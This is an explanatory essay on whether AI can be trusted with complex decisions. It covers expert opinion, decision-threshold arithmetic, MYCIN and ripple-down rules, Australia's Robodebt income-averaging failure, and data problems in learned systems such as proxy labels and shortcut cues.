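# Can AI be trusted with complex decisions, and how soon?

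## What is being claimed, and what makes a decision more complex than yes or no?

Artificial intelligence (AI) refers to computer programs that do work once thought to need human intelligence, such as reading an X-ray, translating a letter or ranking loan applicants. Some only advise a person, who then decides. Others decide by themselves, as when a bank's software blocks a card payment before any employee sees it. Many specialists think a program can sort cases into yes and no (tumour or no tumour, fraud or no fraud) but will not soon replace human judgement where a decision has many options, missing facts and conflicting aims.

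Esther Shein, a freelance technology writer, set out this view in an article for Communications of the ACM, the magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society for computer scientists. The article almost certainly dates from 2017, because Shein cites a magazine piece from that April and describes as recent the chipmaker Nvidia's pledge to train 100,000 developers, which VentureBeat covered on 9 May in *Nvidia plans to train 100,000 developers on deep learning AI in 2017* (2017). Shein interviewed Sue Feldman, president of the consultancy Synthexis, Anne Moxie, an analyst at Nucleus Research, and Tommi Jaakkola, a professor of computer science at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). She concluded that it would be some time before anyone could rely on AI alone in "mission-critical" work, where a failure does serious damage.

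### Four claims in one argument

Feldman told Shein that every data set has biases or holes, so a system trained on one will be biased or short of information. The people who design the algorithms add their own assumptions about how the world works, and software has bugs. Feldman warned that anyone who depends on such systems to be perfect should expect mistakes and even disasters. Feldman is surely right that we can't depend on them to be perfect, but few people expect perfection from a doctor or a loan officer either. It is more useful to compare the system's errors with those of whoever would otherwise decide.

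Moxie's second claim was that AI systems learn from past events, so they cannot predict something that has never happened, or speculate as people do about matters on which they have no data. Ted Lewis and Peter Denning made a narrower claim in a 2018 column, which a letter in Eponymous Pickle's *Case Against Mission Critical Machine Learning* (2019) quotes. They wrote that a network is quite reliable on inputs from the set it was trained on, but that critical systems will also receive new ones. This claim is easier to defend. Every patient is new in some respect, but a program can still give a useful estimate if the patient is similar enough to earlier ones.

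People learn from past events too, and they also miss things. *AI excels at complicated decisions but complex ones demand human judgment*, a 2026 essay by two foresight consultants for the executive-education provider Duke CE, notes that economists and US Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen misjudged the inflation that followed the pandemic. The consultants concede that people predict no better than machines under deep uncertainty, but they want people to stay in charge of decisions made under it because people can redefine a problem and invent an option that has no precedent.

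The third claim is that people must check what the machine produces. Feldman described a partnership in which humans and AI systems "plug each other's blind spots", with the system finding patterns and the human deciding whether to use them. Jaakkola wanted developers to be open about what their systems can and cannot do and state how much confidence a prediction deserves. Feldman's partnership works only if the human catches the machine's errors without overruling too many of its correct answers. Chess suggests that such a partnership may not keep its advantage. Schneier (2025) recounts in *The Role of Humans in an AI-Powered World* that a good player with a good computer could for a while beat either one alone, but then the best computers started to win without help.

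The last claim is about time. Moxie thought it would be "a really long time" before anyone trusted a machine with real medical decisions, and Jaakkola said that AI was "nowhere near" common-sense reasoning in realistic open-ended situations. Both statements are forecasts, and neither follows from the other three claims. A system could depend heavily on its data and still improve quickly. Jaakkola said in the same interview that the number of steps ahead a system could reason, as in games, was growing fast, and by 2026 the consultants writing for Duke CE were describing procurement systems that approve and place orders on their own.

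### Four kinds of system

In 2017, the word "AI" referred to different programs than it usually does now, and the claims do not apply equally to all of them.

A *rule-based system* decides by applying if-then rules that people wrote. A bank might write a rule that raises an alert if a customer sends more than a certain sum to an account opened that week. *Can we trust AI to make decisions?* likens this kind of AI to a checklist or standard operating procedure. Anyone can read the reasons for a result, but the rules stay the same until someone rewrites them. Progress on these systems stalled because people find it exceptionally hard to spell out the rules behind much of what they do every day.

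A *learned system* gets its behaviour from examples. Developers give it past cases, usually with the outcomes attached, and a mathematical procedure adjusts the numbers inside the program until its outputs fit those outcomes as closely as possible. The program then applies the same numbers to new cases. Developers don't write the rule themselves, and often nobody can work out afterwards what it is. Learned and rule-based systems can work together. The Singaporean bank DBS had a rule-based system that flagged suspicious transactions but raised many false alarms. It later added a learned system to rank the alerts, which employees still investigated, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *What Machines Can't Do (Yet) in Real Work Settings*.

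A *language model* is a system trained on large amounts of text that can answer questions, give reasons and use tools. One model can do many jobs for which nobody trained it separately, including writing, coding and translating. Australia's Department of Industry's *International AI safety report 2025* (2025) uses these three examples to explain the term "general-purpose AI". A language model can also take in facts written in ordinary prose, which makes some older findings out of date. In about 2022, MIT Sloan Management Review reported that Stitch Fix, an online clothing retailer, employed thousands of human stylists partly because its recommendation system couldn't use a customer's note about a husband coming home from a posting overseas. A language model can at least read the note, but it may not pick the right dress.

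An *agent* is a language model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a code editor. An agent asked to arrange a patient's follow-up might open the medical record, compare free appointments, book one and write to the patient. A mistake in the first step can spoil all the later ones, and the booking takes effect even if no one has read the agent's reasoning.

### The newer argument from unwritten knowledge

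Since ChatGPT arrived, sceptics have often based their case on *tacit knowledge*, the know-how that people gain through practice and struggle to put into words. MIT SHASS's *Why AI can't replicate the experienced executive's gut instinct* (2026) links the idea to the economist David Autor and to "Polanyi's paradox", the observation that human expertise draws on knowledge that experts cannot write down. In a passage from The Atlantic that Goforth quotes in *Does AI Replace the Expert?*, Autor and James Manyika add the ability to weigh consequences that fall outside the data.

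Brookings' *Why gen AI can't fully replace us (for now)* reports a review of 102 randomised trials of labour-market programmes, such as vocational training, wage subsidies and help with finding work, which gave 668 estimates of impact. On average the effects were statistically insignificant, and they varied enormously between programmes. Features that the reviewers could record, such as the state of the economy, the length of a course and whether participants had a mentor, explained about 30% of the variation. The reviewers suspect that much of the other 70% reflects the skill of the people who ran the programmes, which would never appear in the documents used to train a model.

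The 70% figure does not support so strong a conclusion. An unexplained remainder also contains measurement error and the effects of variables that nobody recorded, a possibility the economists themselves raise, and the calculation does not separate staff skill from these. The Inter-American Development Bank's *Practice Makes Perfect* (2026) gives more vivid examples, such as an experienced nurse's intuition and a caseworker's sense of the field, but no test comparing a nurse with a model on the same patients. Its more distinctive concern is that if AI takes over the routine tasks on which beginners learn, fewer people may acquire the judgement that is supposed to remain human.

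Tacit knowledge is a much bigger obstacle for rule-based systems than for learned ones. A rule-based system can hardly use it, because someone has to state the rule. A learned system can pick up a pattern that no expert has put into words, provided that the experts' practice left traces in the data. For example, a radiologist who cannot explain why a shadow looks wrong has still labelled thousands of shadows. But a learned system cannot pick up skill that leaves no record. How much of a nurse's or a caseworker's skill leaves no record is an empirical question, and the answer will change as people record more of their work.

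### How a probability becomes a yes or a no

A prediction is only part of a yes-or-no decision, so the claim that AI can handle such decisions needs clarifying. Suppose a program estimates from a scan that a patient has a 20% chance of disease. Whether to treat the patient also depends on how much harm each possible mistake would do. Treating a healthy person is a false positive, with harm C_FP, and leaving a sick person untreated is a false negative, with harm C_FN.

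If *p* is the probability of disease, treating carries an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C_FP, since the treatment is a mistake only when the patient is healthy. Holding back carries an expected cost of *p* × C_FN. Treatment is the better bet when the first figure is smaller than the second, which happens when

*p* > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for treatment is 10%, so the patient with a 20% chance of disease should have the treatment. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold rises to 50% and the same patient should go without, even though the program's prediction has not changed.

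Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer brought this reasoning into medicine with a 1975 paper in the New England Journal of Medicine, according to *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* Their version, as described in *The threshold model revisited*, assigns a value to each of four situations: treated or untreated, with or without the disease. The threshold is the probability of disease at which treating and not treating have equal expected value. *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making* gives the formula as 1 / (1 + benefit/harm), where the benefit is what treatment does for the sick and the harm is what it does to the healthy. This is the same rule in different notation, since a miss loses the benefit and a false alarm causes the harm.

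Doctors' thresholds for treating a disease vary widely. They may treat for malaria even when it is not very probable, because it kills quickly, but they want to be nearly certain before starting chemotherapy for a suspicious spot in the lung. Both examples come from *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*. A program trained only to recognise malaria or cancer cannot learn these thresholds from its images. Someone has to specify how harmful each kind of mistake would be, so even the simplest yes-or-no decision involves a judgement about what matters.

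### Choosing among several options

A single threshold is not enough to choose among more than two options, but the principle behind it still applies. Expected utility theory is the standard mathematical account of choice under uncertainty. Its general rule, as *Rational decision making in medicine* states it, is to choose the option with the highest expected value. An option's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the probability of that outcome.

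A hypothetical patient has a mass in the lung with a 0.3 chance of being cancer. The doctor can take a tissue sample (a biopsy) now, scan again in three months, or do nothing. Each outcome gets a score from 0 to 100 for how well the patient fares, including survival, discomfort and worry.

| Option | Value if cancer | Value if no cancer | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biopsy now | 70 | 90 | 84.0 |
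| Scan in three months | 55 | 98 | 85.1 |
| Do nothing | 20 | 100 | 76.0 |

The sum for the biopsy is 0.3 × 70 + 0.7 × 90 = 84. The later scan scores a little over one point higher, because it spares most patients a needle in the lung and still catches a cancer fairly early.

Now suppose that this patient tends to miss appointments. A scan that may never happen is worth less to someone who has cancer, so its value in that column falls from 55 to 40. The scan's expected value drops to 80.6, which makes the biopsy the better choice at 84. The picture of the lung and the 0.3 probability of cancer are unchanged. The fact that reversed the decision would be in the appointment records or a receptionist's memory.

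The same figures give two thresholds. For the reliable patient, doing nothing is best when the chance of cancer is below about 5%, the later scan is best from there to about 35%, and the biopsy is best above that. Missed appointments lower the upper threshold to about 21%, so the biopsy becomes the best choice for a patient with a 30% chance of cancer. *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease* describes a similar model, published by Pauker and a co-author in 1980, with one threshold for testing and a higher one for treating without further tests.

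### What makes a decision open-ended

The lung case is still tidy because someone has already filled in the table. An *open-ended decision* has several options, incomplete information and more than one defensible answer, and most of the difficulty is filling in the table.

Someone must first decide which options to list. A real doctor might add a different kind of scan, a second opinion or immediate surgery. A 2026 study by RAND, a research organisation, distinguishes structuring a decision (defining the problem and its options) from choosing among the options, and the consultants writing for Duke CE borrow this distinction. Whoever structures the decision may settle it before anyone chooses. An AI system that leaves the biopsy off the list has in effect ruled it out, even if a doctor makes the final choice.

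An option can also lead to further decisions. If the doctor chooses "Scan in three months," they will have to decide again when the new images arrive, so the value of 55 includes a guess about how well that later decision will go. Three options at each of four steps make 81 possible paths. The number of paths grows in the same way for an agent in any long task.

Missing facts also make a decision more complex. MIT Sloan Management Review describes a life-insurance system that could not determine from a prescription for an anti-nausea drug whether the applicant was having chemotherapy or had morning sickness. A human underwriter could not have determined this either without the rest of the file. Deciding well includes noticing that a fact is missing and judging whether finding it is worth the time and money.

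People may also disagree about the aims. Suppose the patient who misses appointments dreads needles, and would score a biopsy at 85 instead of 90 if the mass proved harmless. The biopsy's expected value falls to 80.5, so the later scan, at 80.6, is again slightly ahead. No further medical evidence could prove the patient wrong about the 85. Schneier gives public examples, such as immigration policy, or the conflict between one person's right to play music and a neighbour's right to quiet.

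The biggest problem for anyone testing an AI system is the lack of *ground truth*, the correct answer against which to score its output. A biopsy will usually show whether a mass was cancer, but not whether waiting would have been the better choice. A patient who waits and does badly may still have made the best choice given the odds, and nobody can see how the same patient would have done without waiting.

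None of this depends on how many answers the question allows. Whether a company should enter a new market is a yes-or-no question, but Duke CE lists it among the decisions that will remain hard to automate, because no one can validate the answer in advance. Whether a bank transfer is suspicious is also a yes-or-no question, and a manager at DBS says in the MIT Sloan Management Review article that the answer will always have a subjective element. In chess, by contrast, a player may have thirty legal moves and a very long game ahead, yet everyone agrees on what counts as winning, and machines surpassed the best human players long ago. The decisions AI handles well are therefore better described as those whose results someone can check easily and often, rather than as yes-or-no decisions.

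### Three things that "trust" can mean

A person may not trust AI with a decision because they think it decides badly. They may instead think that it could well be good, but that nobody has shown it. Or they may accept the evidence that it decides well and still think it should not be the one to decide. This last objection is about *decision authority*, the power to make a decision that takes effect rather than only give advice.

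Shein's three experts raised different doubts. Feldman's remarks about biased data concern how well systems decide. Jaakkola asked for evidence, in the form of known limits and stated confidence. Moxie doubted how well systems perform when events are unexpected, but told Shein that a machine might well be capable of making medical decisions and questioned "whether humans would allow that". Moxie also personally preferred a doctor. Higher scores on medical tests do not answer either point, because neither was based on poor performance.

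Any one of the three can hold without the others. *AI Can Make Decisions Better Than People Do* (Mims, 2025) reports that Chris Urmson, chief executive of the self-driving truck company Aurora Innovation, insists that its driverless trucks are less likely to kill someone than trucks driven by humans. Bridget Mary McCormack, who runs the American Arbitration Association and is a former chief justice of Michigan's supreme court, expects its AI Arbitrator to settle some disputes better than most humans would. Both are claims about performance from people whose organisations offer the product, so a cautious listener will also want evidence. Even with that evidence, someone could still want a human to hear the dispute.

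Schneier would separate decisions based on facts, which should go to whichever of human or machine is more accurate, from decisions based on judgement, which should stay with people. Humans might work out the rules, and machines might then apply them and send the hard cases back. The lung case suggests, though, that a single decision often depends on both facts and judgement. The 0.3 is factual, and a machine may estimate it better than any doctor. The 90 for a biopsy that finds nothing depends on what the patient can bear, so a patient could reasonably accept the first number from a machine but insist on supplying the second.

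## How do rule-based systems decide, and where do they fail?

MYCIN, a program that Edward Shortliffe and colleagues built at Stanford in the 1970s, advised doctors on which antibiotics to give patients with meningitis or a bacterial blood infection. The choice is complex because treatment often has to start before the laboratory identifies the microbe, several drugs may work, and any of the facts may be missing or doubtful. MYCIN was an *expert system*, a program that applies a specialist's knowledge to individual cases, and it stored nearly all of that knowledge as if-then rules.

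### From a rule to a prescription

*The Structure of the MYCIN System* (Van Melle, 1978) gives a typical rule. If the organism is gram-negative (a result of the dye test laboratories use to sort bacteria), is rod-shaped and grows without oxygen, that is suggestive evidence, of strength 0.6, that it is *Bacteroides*. MYCIN eventually had about 500 such rules.

MYCIN used *backward chaining*, which means it started from its goal and worked back to the facts instead of running through its rules in order. *Details of the Consultation System* breaks the goal into four decisions: which organisms are causing significant disease, what they probably are, which drugs might work against them, and which drug or combination is best. MYCIN first had to establish whether any organism needed treatment. One rule stated that an organism needs treatment if it is causing significant disease. Another stated that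 an organism from a normally sterile part of the body is probably significant. No rule could work out where the sample came from, so the program prompted the doctor for that information. The answer determined whether the lowest rule in the chain applied, which helped determine whether the one above it did. If the doctor didn't know, MYCIN dropped that rule and tried others.

In van Melle's sample consultation, a 55-year-old man has a gram-negative rod in his blood that the laboratory has not yet identified. After 50 or 60 questions, MYCIN lists four candidates, including *E. coli*. It recommends a single drug, gentamicin, because that covers all four. It calculates the dose from the patient's weight and advises changing it if his kidneys fail. At any question, the doctor can type WHY to see the rule the program is trying to apply.

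MYCIN had 120 organisms on its list. *Major Lessons from This Work*, the closing chapter of the project's 1984 book, calculates that treating for the six most likely would allow about a billion combinations, though many make no medical sense.

### How certainty factors work

MYCIN's rules rarely gave a definite conclusion, so each fact and each rule carried a *certainty factor*, a number from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). When a rule had several conditions, MYCIN multiplied the rule's certainty factor by that of its least certain condition. For example, if a rule with a factor of 0.8 had three conditions with factors of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6, its conclusion got 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. If any condition scored 0.2 or less, MYCIN abandoned the rule, mainly to spare the doctor questions that would make little difference.

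Often two rules supported the same conclusion. When both factors were positive, MYCIN combined them with the formula

CF = CF1 + CF2 × (1 − CF1).

If one rule gives *E. coli* a certainty of 0.6 and another gives it 0.5, the combined certainty is 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8. The second rule closes half of the 0.4 gap between the first rule's value and 1. The order of the rules doesn't matter, since 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5 is also 0.8, and the total can never exceed 1.

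The formula treats each rule as separate evidence. Ten weak rules of 0.3 each would bring a conclusion to 0.97, which is reasonable if they rest on ten unrelated findings but not if they describe the same finding in ten ways. A high fever and a high white cell count, for example, both reflect how severe an infection is. MYCIN had no safeguard against counting such overlapping evidence twice, so its rule writers had to watch for it. In *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, Heckerman and Shortliffe later recommended belief networks instead, which are grounded in probability theory and overcome many of these limitations.

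MYCIN's developers also came to think that a certainty factor measured more than belief. A high figure for a streptococcus reflected both how likely the infection was and how dangerous it would be to leave it untreated. The treatment threshold in the previous section keeps these separate. The developers wanted to do the same, but the infectious-disease experts were unwilling or unable to supply that many numbers.

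### The test against Stanford's specialists

*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) compared the program with doctors on ten difficult cases of meningitis. A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods picked the cases from a county hospital's records. Five members of Stanford's infectious-disease faculty, a research fellow, a resident (a doctor in specialist training) and a medical student each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries given to MYCIN. The researchers added MYCIN's prescription and the treatment each patient had actually received, for a total of ten prescriptions per case.

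Eight specialists from other institutions then judged all 100 prescriptions. They did not know who had written each one, or that one of the prescribers was a computer. They rated a prescription acceptable if it matched their own choice or was a reasonable alternative.

| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" (out of 80) | Cases in which most judges accepted the treatment (out of 10) | Cases in which the treatment missed a treatable microbe |
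|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Highest-rated faculty member | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Doctors who treated the patients | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Lowest-rated faculty member | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

The faculty averaged 55.5%. MYCIN beat the best of them by two ratings out of 80, on ten cases, which is far too little to show that it prescribed better. But the result does support the claim that it performed about as well as specialists within this narrow field. The extent of the judges' disagreement also makes MYCIN's score of 65% look less like failure. In one case, MYCIN prescribed penicillin alone, as four judges had. The other four wanted a second drug and marked MYCIN's answer unacceptable.

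The test did leave out part of a doctor's work. Somebody else had examined the patients and decided what belonged in the summaries.

Although MYCIN made good decisions, it never reached the hospital wards, and its developers stopped work on its medical knowledge in 1978. *Major Lessons from This Work* attributes this largely to how impractical the program was to use. A doctor had to type answers to dozens of questions, some of them about results already stored on other computers in the same building, and could not volunteer an important fact before the program asked for it. Most doctors would rather phone a colleague.

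### Why experts cannot simply write down what they know

Specialists and programmers developed MYCIN's rules through long collaboration. Typically, a specialist stated a piece of medical knowledge in English, a programmer turned it into a rule, and they ran cases together to find where the conclusions went wrong. The first versions of the rules were often too general. Experts also disagreed with each other, and the best solution the team found was to put one person, a "czar", in charge of keeping the rules consistent. By 1984, the developers regarded getting knowledge out of experts as the critical bottleneck in building such systems.

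Tacit knowledge is one reason for this. Compton and Jansen, who studied the problems of maintaining an expert system, found a subtler one. They argue that experts never report how they reached a decision but instead justify it, and that the justification depends on the context in which someone asks for it. Richards (2009), in *Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research*, gives the example that "it croaks" is a good reason for calling an animal a frog rather than a leopard, but doesn't distinguish a frog from a toad. The expert who gave that reason answered correctly and honestly, and the mistake was to turn the answer into a rule for all animals.

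If this is right, longer interviews will not solve the problem, because the expert cannot list all the comparisons that future cases will require.

### GARVAN-ES1 and the cost of upkeep

Compton and Jansen studied GARVAN-ES1, a system that the Garvan Institute in Sydney put into routine use in 1984. It added comments to thyroid blood test results to help general practitioners interpret them. Gaines and Compton write in *Induction of Ripple-Down Rules Applied to Modeling Large Databases* that it handled about 6,000 reports a year and had become difficult to maintain by the time it grew to some 650 rules covering 60 diagnoses.

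The system was harder to repair than it looked because the rules affected one another. Each rule could be read separately, but one rule's conclusion might be another's condition, and several rules might apply to the same patient. Changing a rule to fix one error could therefore unintentionally change the results for other patients.

Compton and Jansen's remedy was *ripple-down rules*, in which only one rule decides each case. When a rule gives a wrong answer, the expert attaches an exception to it rather than editing it. The program also stores the case that prompted each rule, so the expert can see how the new case differs and write an exception that separates the two.

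Gaines and Compton work through an example from the thyroid system. If two hormone readings were low, the program gave diagnosis 32, unless a third hormone was high, in which case an exception changed the diagnosis to 11. A new patient met all these conditions, but the right answer was diagnosis 15. The expert compared the new patient's record with that of the patient who had prompted the rule for diagnosis 11 and found three relevant differences. The expert chose one, that the new patient was sick, and added an exception that gave diagnosis 15 if the patient was also sick. The earlier patient was not sick and so kept diagnosis 11, and the change could not affect anyone whose case fell under a different rule.

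When the researchers rebuilt GARVAN-ES1 this way, they needed about 550 rules, which were simpler than the old ones, and they could add ten rules an hour instead of about two a day. Laboratories still use this approach. *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules* reports that they use more than 800 sets of rules built with one company's software, that pathologists typically add a rule in a minute or two, and that over 80% of the patient-specific reports go out without a human check. Many of these figures come from the company, in which Compton discloses a small shareholding.

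Ripple-down rules make exceptions easy to add, but new exceptions keep coming up. The largest set in use has about 16,000 rules. Each new exception is also a guess based on very few cases. For example, the feature "sick" separated two thyroid patients, but only later patients could show whether it was the right feature to pick.

### Cases that the rules do not cover

An expert can correct a rule-based system's errors only after noticing them, and such systems are poor at signalling them. The Stanford computer scientist John McCarthy (1984), in *Some Expert System Need Common Sense*, called these systems brittle, meaning that they are hard to extend beyond their original purpose and usually give no sign when they reach their limits. He gave the example of a patient with cholera bacteria in the intestines. MYCIN would recommend two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would probably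 kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely have died long before, because cholera's diarrhoea needs its own treatment. MYCIN had rules about bacteria and drugs but no representation of illness or death.

Unfamiliar words were less of a problem. When a user entered a bacterium that was not on its list, MYCIN replied "unrecognized response", so the doctor at least knew to look elsewhere. The dangerous cases were unfamiliar situations described entirely in familiar words. McCarthy once entered, out of mischief, that a sample of amniotic fluid had come from a male patient, and MYCIN accepted it.

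Doctors would have spotted both problems immediately, and McCarthy thought MYCIN did reasonably well as long as its user had common sense and understood its limits. That defence depends on a person reading the advice before anyone acts on it.

Programmers can build in some protection. Compton, Preston and colleagues, in *Knowledge based systems that have some idea of their limits*, had a program record the values in earlier cases decided by the same rules and warn when a new case fell outside them. In a first study, they rebuilt 600 rules of a medical system by hand, and the warnings caught every error, though in about 40% of cases the warning was unnecessary. In larger tests with a simulated expert, the warnings caught many but not all errors. One weakness is that the method checks each fact separately. If a rule has already dealt with a child on a low dose and an adult on a high dose, a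 child on a high dose will trigger no warning.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme applied a bad rule, which took no special expertise to write, to hundreds of thousands of people. The Department of Human Services devised the scheme to recover supposed overpayments to welfare recipients going back to the 2010–11 financial year, and the government began it as a budget measure in 2015.

The robodebt scheme relied heavily on *income averaging*. The department assessed benefits by the fortnight, but the scheme spread a person's annual income evenly across the year. ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts* explains that the scheme then based debts on the difference between this average and the income the person had reported.

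A simplified example with invented figures shows how this could go wrong. Suppose the benefit is $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100. A student earns $2,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of the year and claims no benefit. For the other 13, the student has no work, truthfully reports no income and receives the full $500 each fortnight.

The student's income for the year is $26,000, which averages $1,000 a fortnight over all 26 fortnights. At that income, the benefit would fall by $450, to $50. The averaging rule therefore calculates an overpayment of $450 for each of the 13 fortnights on benefit, a total debt of $5,850, even though the student owes nothing.

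Income averaging worked only for people who earned the same amount every fortnight, and many people on benefits do not. Peter Whiteford, who analysed the scheme for the later inquiry, points out in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that students were especially exposed to errors because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude* reports that the scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people between July 2015 and November 2019, or roughly A$4,000 each. The errors were known for most of that time. The scheme was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by APRA, the country's financial regulator, and Whiteford warned about averaging in 2017. Tribunal members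 also struck down averaging in many individual cases, as Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* recounts. The government did not announce until November 2019 that it would stop raising debts on averaging alone.

In August 2022, a royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, began investigating Robodebt under Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland. The official summary of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme states that averaging, as the scheme used it, produced inaccurate results and did not comply with the law. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese quoted the commission's verdict that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The commission heard from mothers whose children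 had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

Holmes had expected to learn how such an unreliable method became government policy, but was startled by the many other ways the robodebt scheme failed the public interest, according to the preface reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). The Standard's *Dozens of findings after inquiry into robodebt scheme* says that Holmes's report made 57 recommendations, including one for a body with the power to monitor automated decision-making, and referred some people for possible civil or criminal action.

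### When rules are still the better choice

Robodebt reflects badly on a particular rule and the officials who kept it, but it also shows one advantage of rules. Anyone who knew how the calculation worked could see its flaw and construct a counterexample in a few minutes, as above, and a tribunal could compare it with the law. If a learned system had produced the same debts, critics could still have shown that many were false, but they would have had more trouble showing why. However, being able to read the rule did not protect anyone until somebody with the power to stop the scheme acted on what the critics had found.

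Rules are also easy to test. A trial on a few dozen people with irregular work and complete payslips would have exposed the averaging error before the first letter went out. Maintenance of ripple-down systems includes this kind of test, since the system must still answer the stored cases correctly after a new exception is added.

Rule-based systems also sometimes handle unfamiliar data better than learned systems do. *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules* describes an IBM project to clean up Indian street addresses. Rules and learned systems did about equally well on addresses from the region that supplied the examples, but the rules did much better on addresses from the whole country, presumably because the people who wrote the rules understood what an address should look like.

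MYCIN's developers concluded that rule-based systems like theirs suit problems with a fixed list of possible answers, a limited vocabulary and a scope narrow enough for people to write and refine the rules in reasonable time. It also helps if the criteria change slowly. An income test fits this description well. The law sets the rate and the period, so a program given a person's true earnings for each fortnight could calculate the benefit correctly every time. Deciding whether a family needs support does not fit, because people will disagree about which facts count.

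Language models can make up for one old weakness of rule-based systems, their difficulty with ordinary prose. MYCIN's developers tried to let doctors describe a patient in their own words, but the program missed many of the facts, so they kept to fixed questions. A language model could now read the doctor's notes or a stack of payslips and pass the facts to a rule-based system, which would apply criteria that anyone can inspect. Someone would still have to check the reading, since the rules would process a wrong figure as if it were correct. A language model also could not have worked out which fortnights the student had worked from the yearly total of $26,000 alone.

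## How do learned systems depend on their data, and what happens outside it?

Learned systems avoid the bottleneck that slowed MYCIN's developers, because they work from past cases instead of written rules. Each case has a description *x*, such as a patient's age and test results, and a *label* *y*, the recorded answer. The system is a formula *f* containing adjustable numbers, and training changes those numbers to make the average error as small as possible:

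average error = (1/*n*) × [L(*f*(*x*₁), *y*₁) + L(*f*(*x*₂), *y*₂) + … + L(*f*(*x*ₙ), *y*ₙ)].

Here *n* is the number of cases and *L* is a penalty that grows as the output moves away from the label. If the system predicts a patient's medical bills, for example, *L* might be the square of the difference between the predicted and actual amounts.

Three weaknesses follow from this formula. The penalty compares the output with the recorded label, so the system learns to predict that label even if something else matters more. The system can rely on any feature that lowers the average penalty, even one unrelated to the cause. And the average covers only past cases, so a low average doesn't guarantee good performance on different kinds of cases. Developers normally test a system on past cases kept out of training, but these usually come from the same records, so a good score can hide all three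 problems.

### Health cost in place of health need

Many American health systems offer extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments, to patients with complex needs. This help is expensive, so commercial software ranks the patients by score. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score.

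The program's developers had trained it to predict what each patient would cost in the following year. Cost was a *proxy label*, a recorded quantity used in place of the one that matters, in this case the need for care. The hospital in the study automatically put forward patients in the top 3% of scores. Obermeyer and colleagues report that, at that cut-off, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8.

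The program did not use race as an input. The gap arose because care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less, on average, than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. All the patients had insurance, but poverty, lack of transport, distrust and doctors' attitudes can still keep people from getting care. A program that predicts cost accurately will therefore tend to rank a Black patient below an equally ill White one.

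The program predicted cost accurately. At the median score, care went on to cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that the program would therefore have passed a conventional validation.

To estimate the effect on patients, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until Black and White patients at the cut-off were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the automatically selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

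They also trained new predictors on the same hospital's records, changing only the label. The top-scoring group was 14.1% Black when the label was total cost, and 26.7% Black when it was the number of chronic conditions that flared up that year. The second predictor was worse at finding expensive patients, since its top 3% accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the cost predictor. Which predictor is better depends on whether the hospital wants to find expensive patients or ill ones, and collecting more data would not answer that question.

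A count of chronic conditions is itself a proxy, since a patient who never sees a doctor gets no diagnosis. Blood pressure, blood sugar and other measurements showed the same pattern, which partly addresses this problem.

Feldman's warning about biased data only partly fits this case. The cost records were accurate, and the mistake was in what people chose to predict. Doctors, who had the final say on most enrolments, did little to correct it. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, while a random draw from patients with the same scores would have been 18.3% Black. Picking the patients with the most predicted illness at each score would have raised the share to 26.9%.

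### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, US researchers tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. One program learned readable rules, one of which was that a history of asthma lowers the risk of death.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains that asthmatics with pneumonia died less often than other pneumonia patients because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked well. If a hospital had used this pattern to send asthmatics home, it would have taken away the care that produced the pattern. Asthma was a *shortcut cue*, a feature that predicts well in the training data for a reason that will not hold in use.

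The project's most accurate systems were neural networks, whose many adjustable numbers are very hard to interpret. Researchers often measure accuracy by the *area under the curve* (AUC), which here is the chance that the system gives a randomly chosen patient who died a higher risk score than a randomly chosen survivor. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. On one set of patients, the networks reached 0.86, while logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up weighted factors, reached 0.77.

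The team chose logistic regression anyway. That model had also learned to treat asthma as protective, but anyone could see the weight it gave asthma and change it. The team knew how to correct the networks for asthma too, but worried that the networks might have learned other dangerous patterns that nobody had noticed, for instance about pregnant women, who may also receive aggressive treatment.

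Caruana and colleagues later trained a newer kind of readable model on 9,847 patients from the project, and asthma again appeared protective. So did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, probably for the same reason. The model also predicted a lower risk for patients with no recorded result for a certain kidney test. This suggests that doctors rarely order the test for people who look healthy, so the model had partly learned the doctors' judgement.
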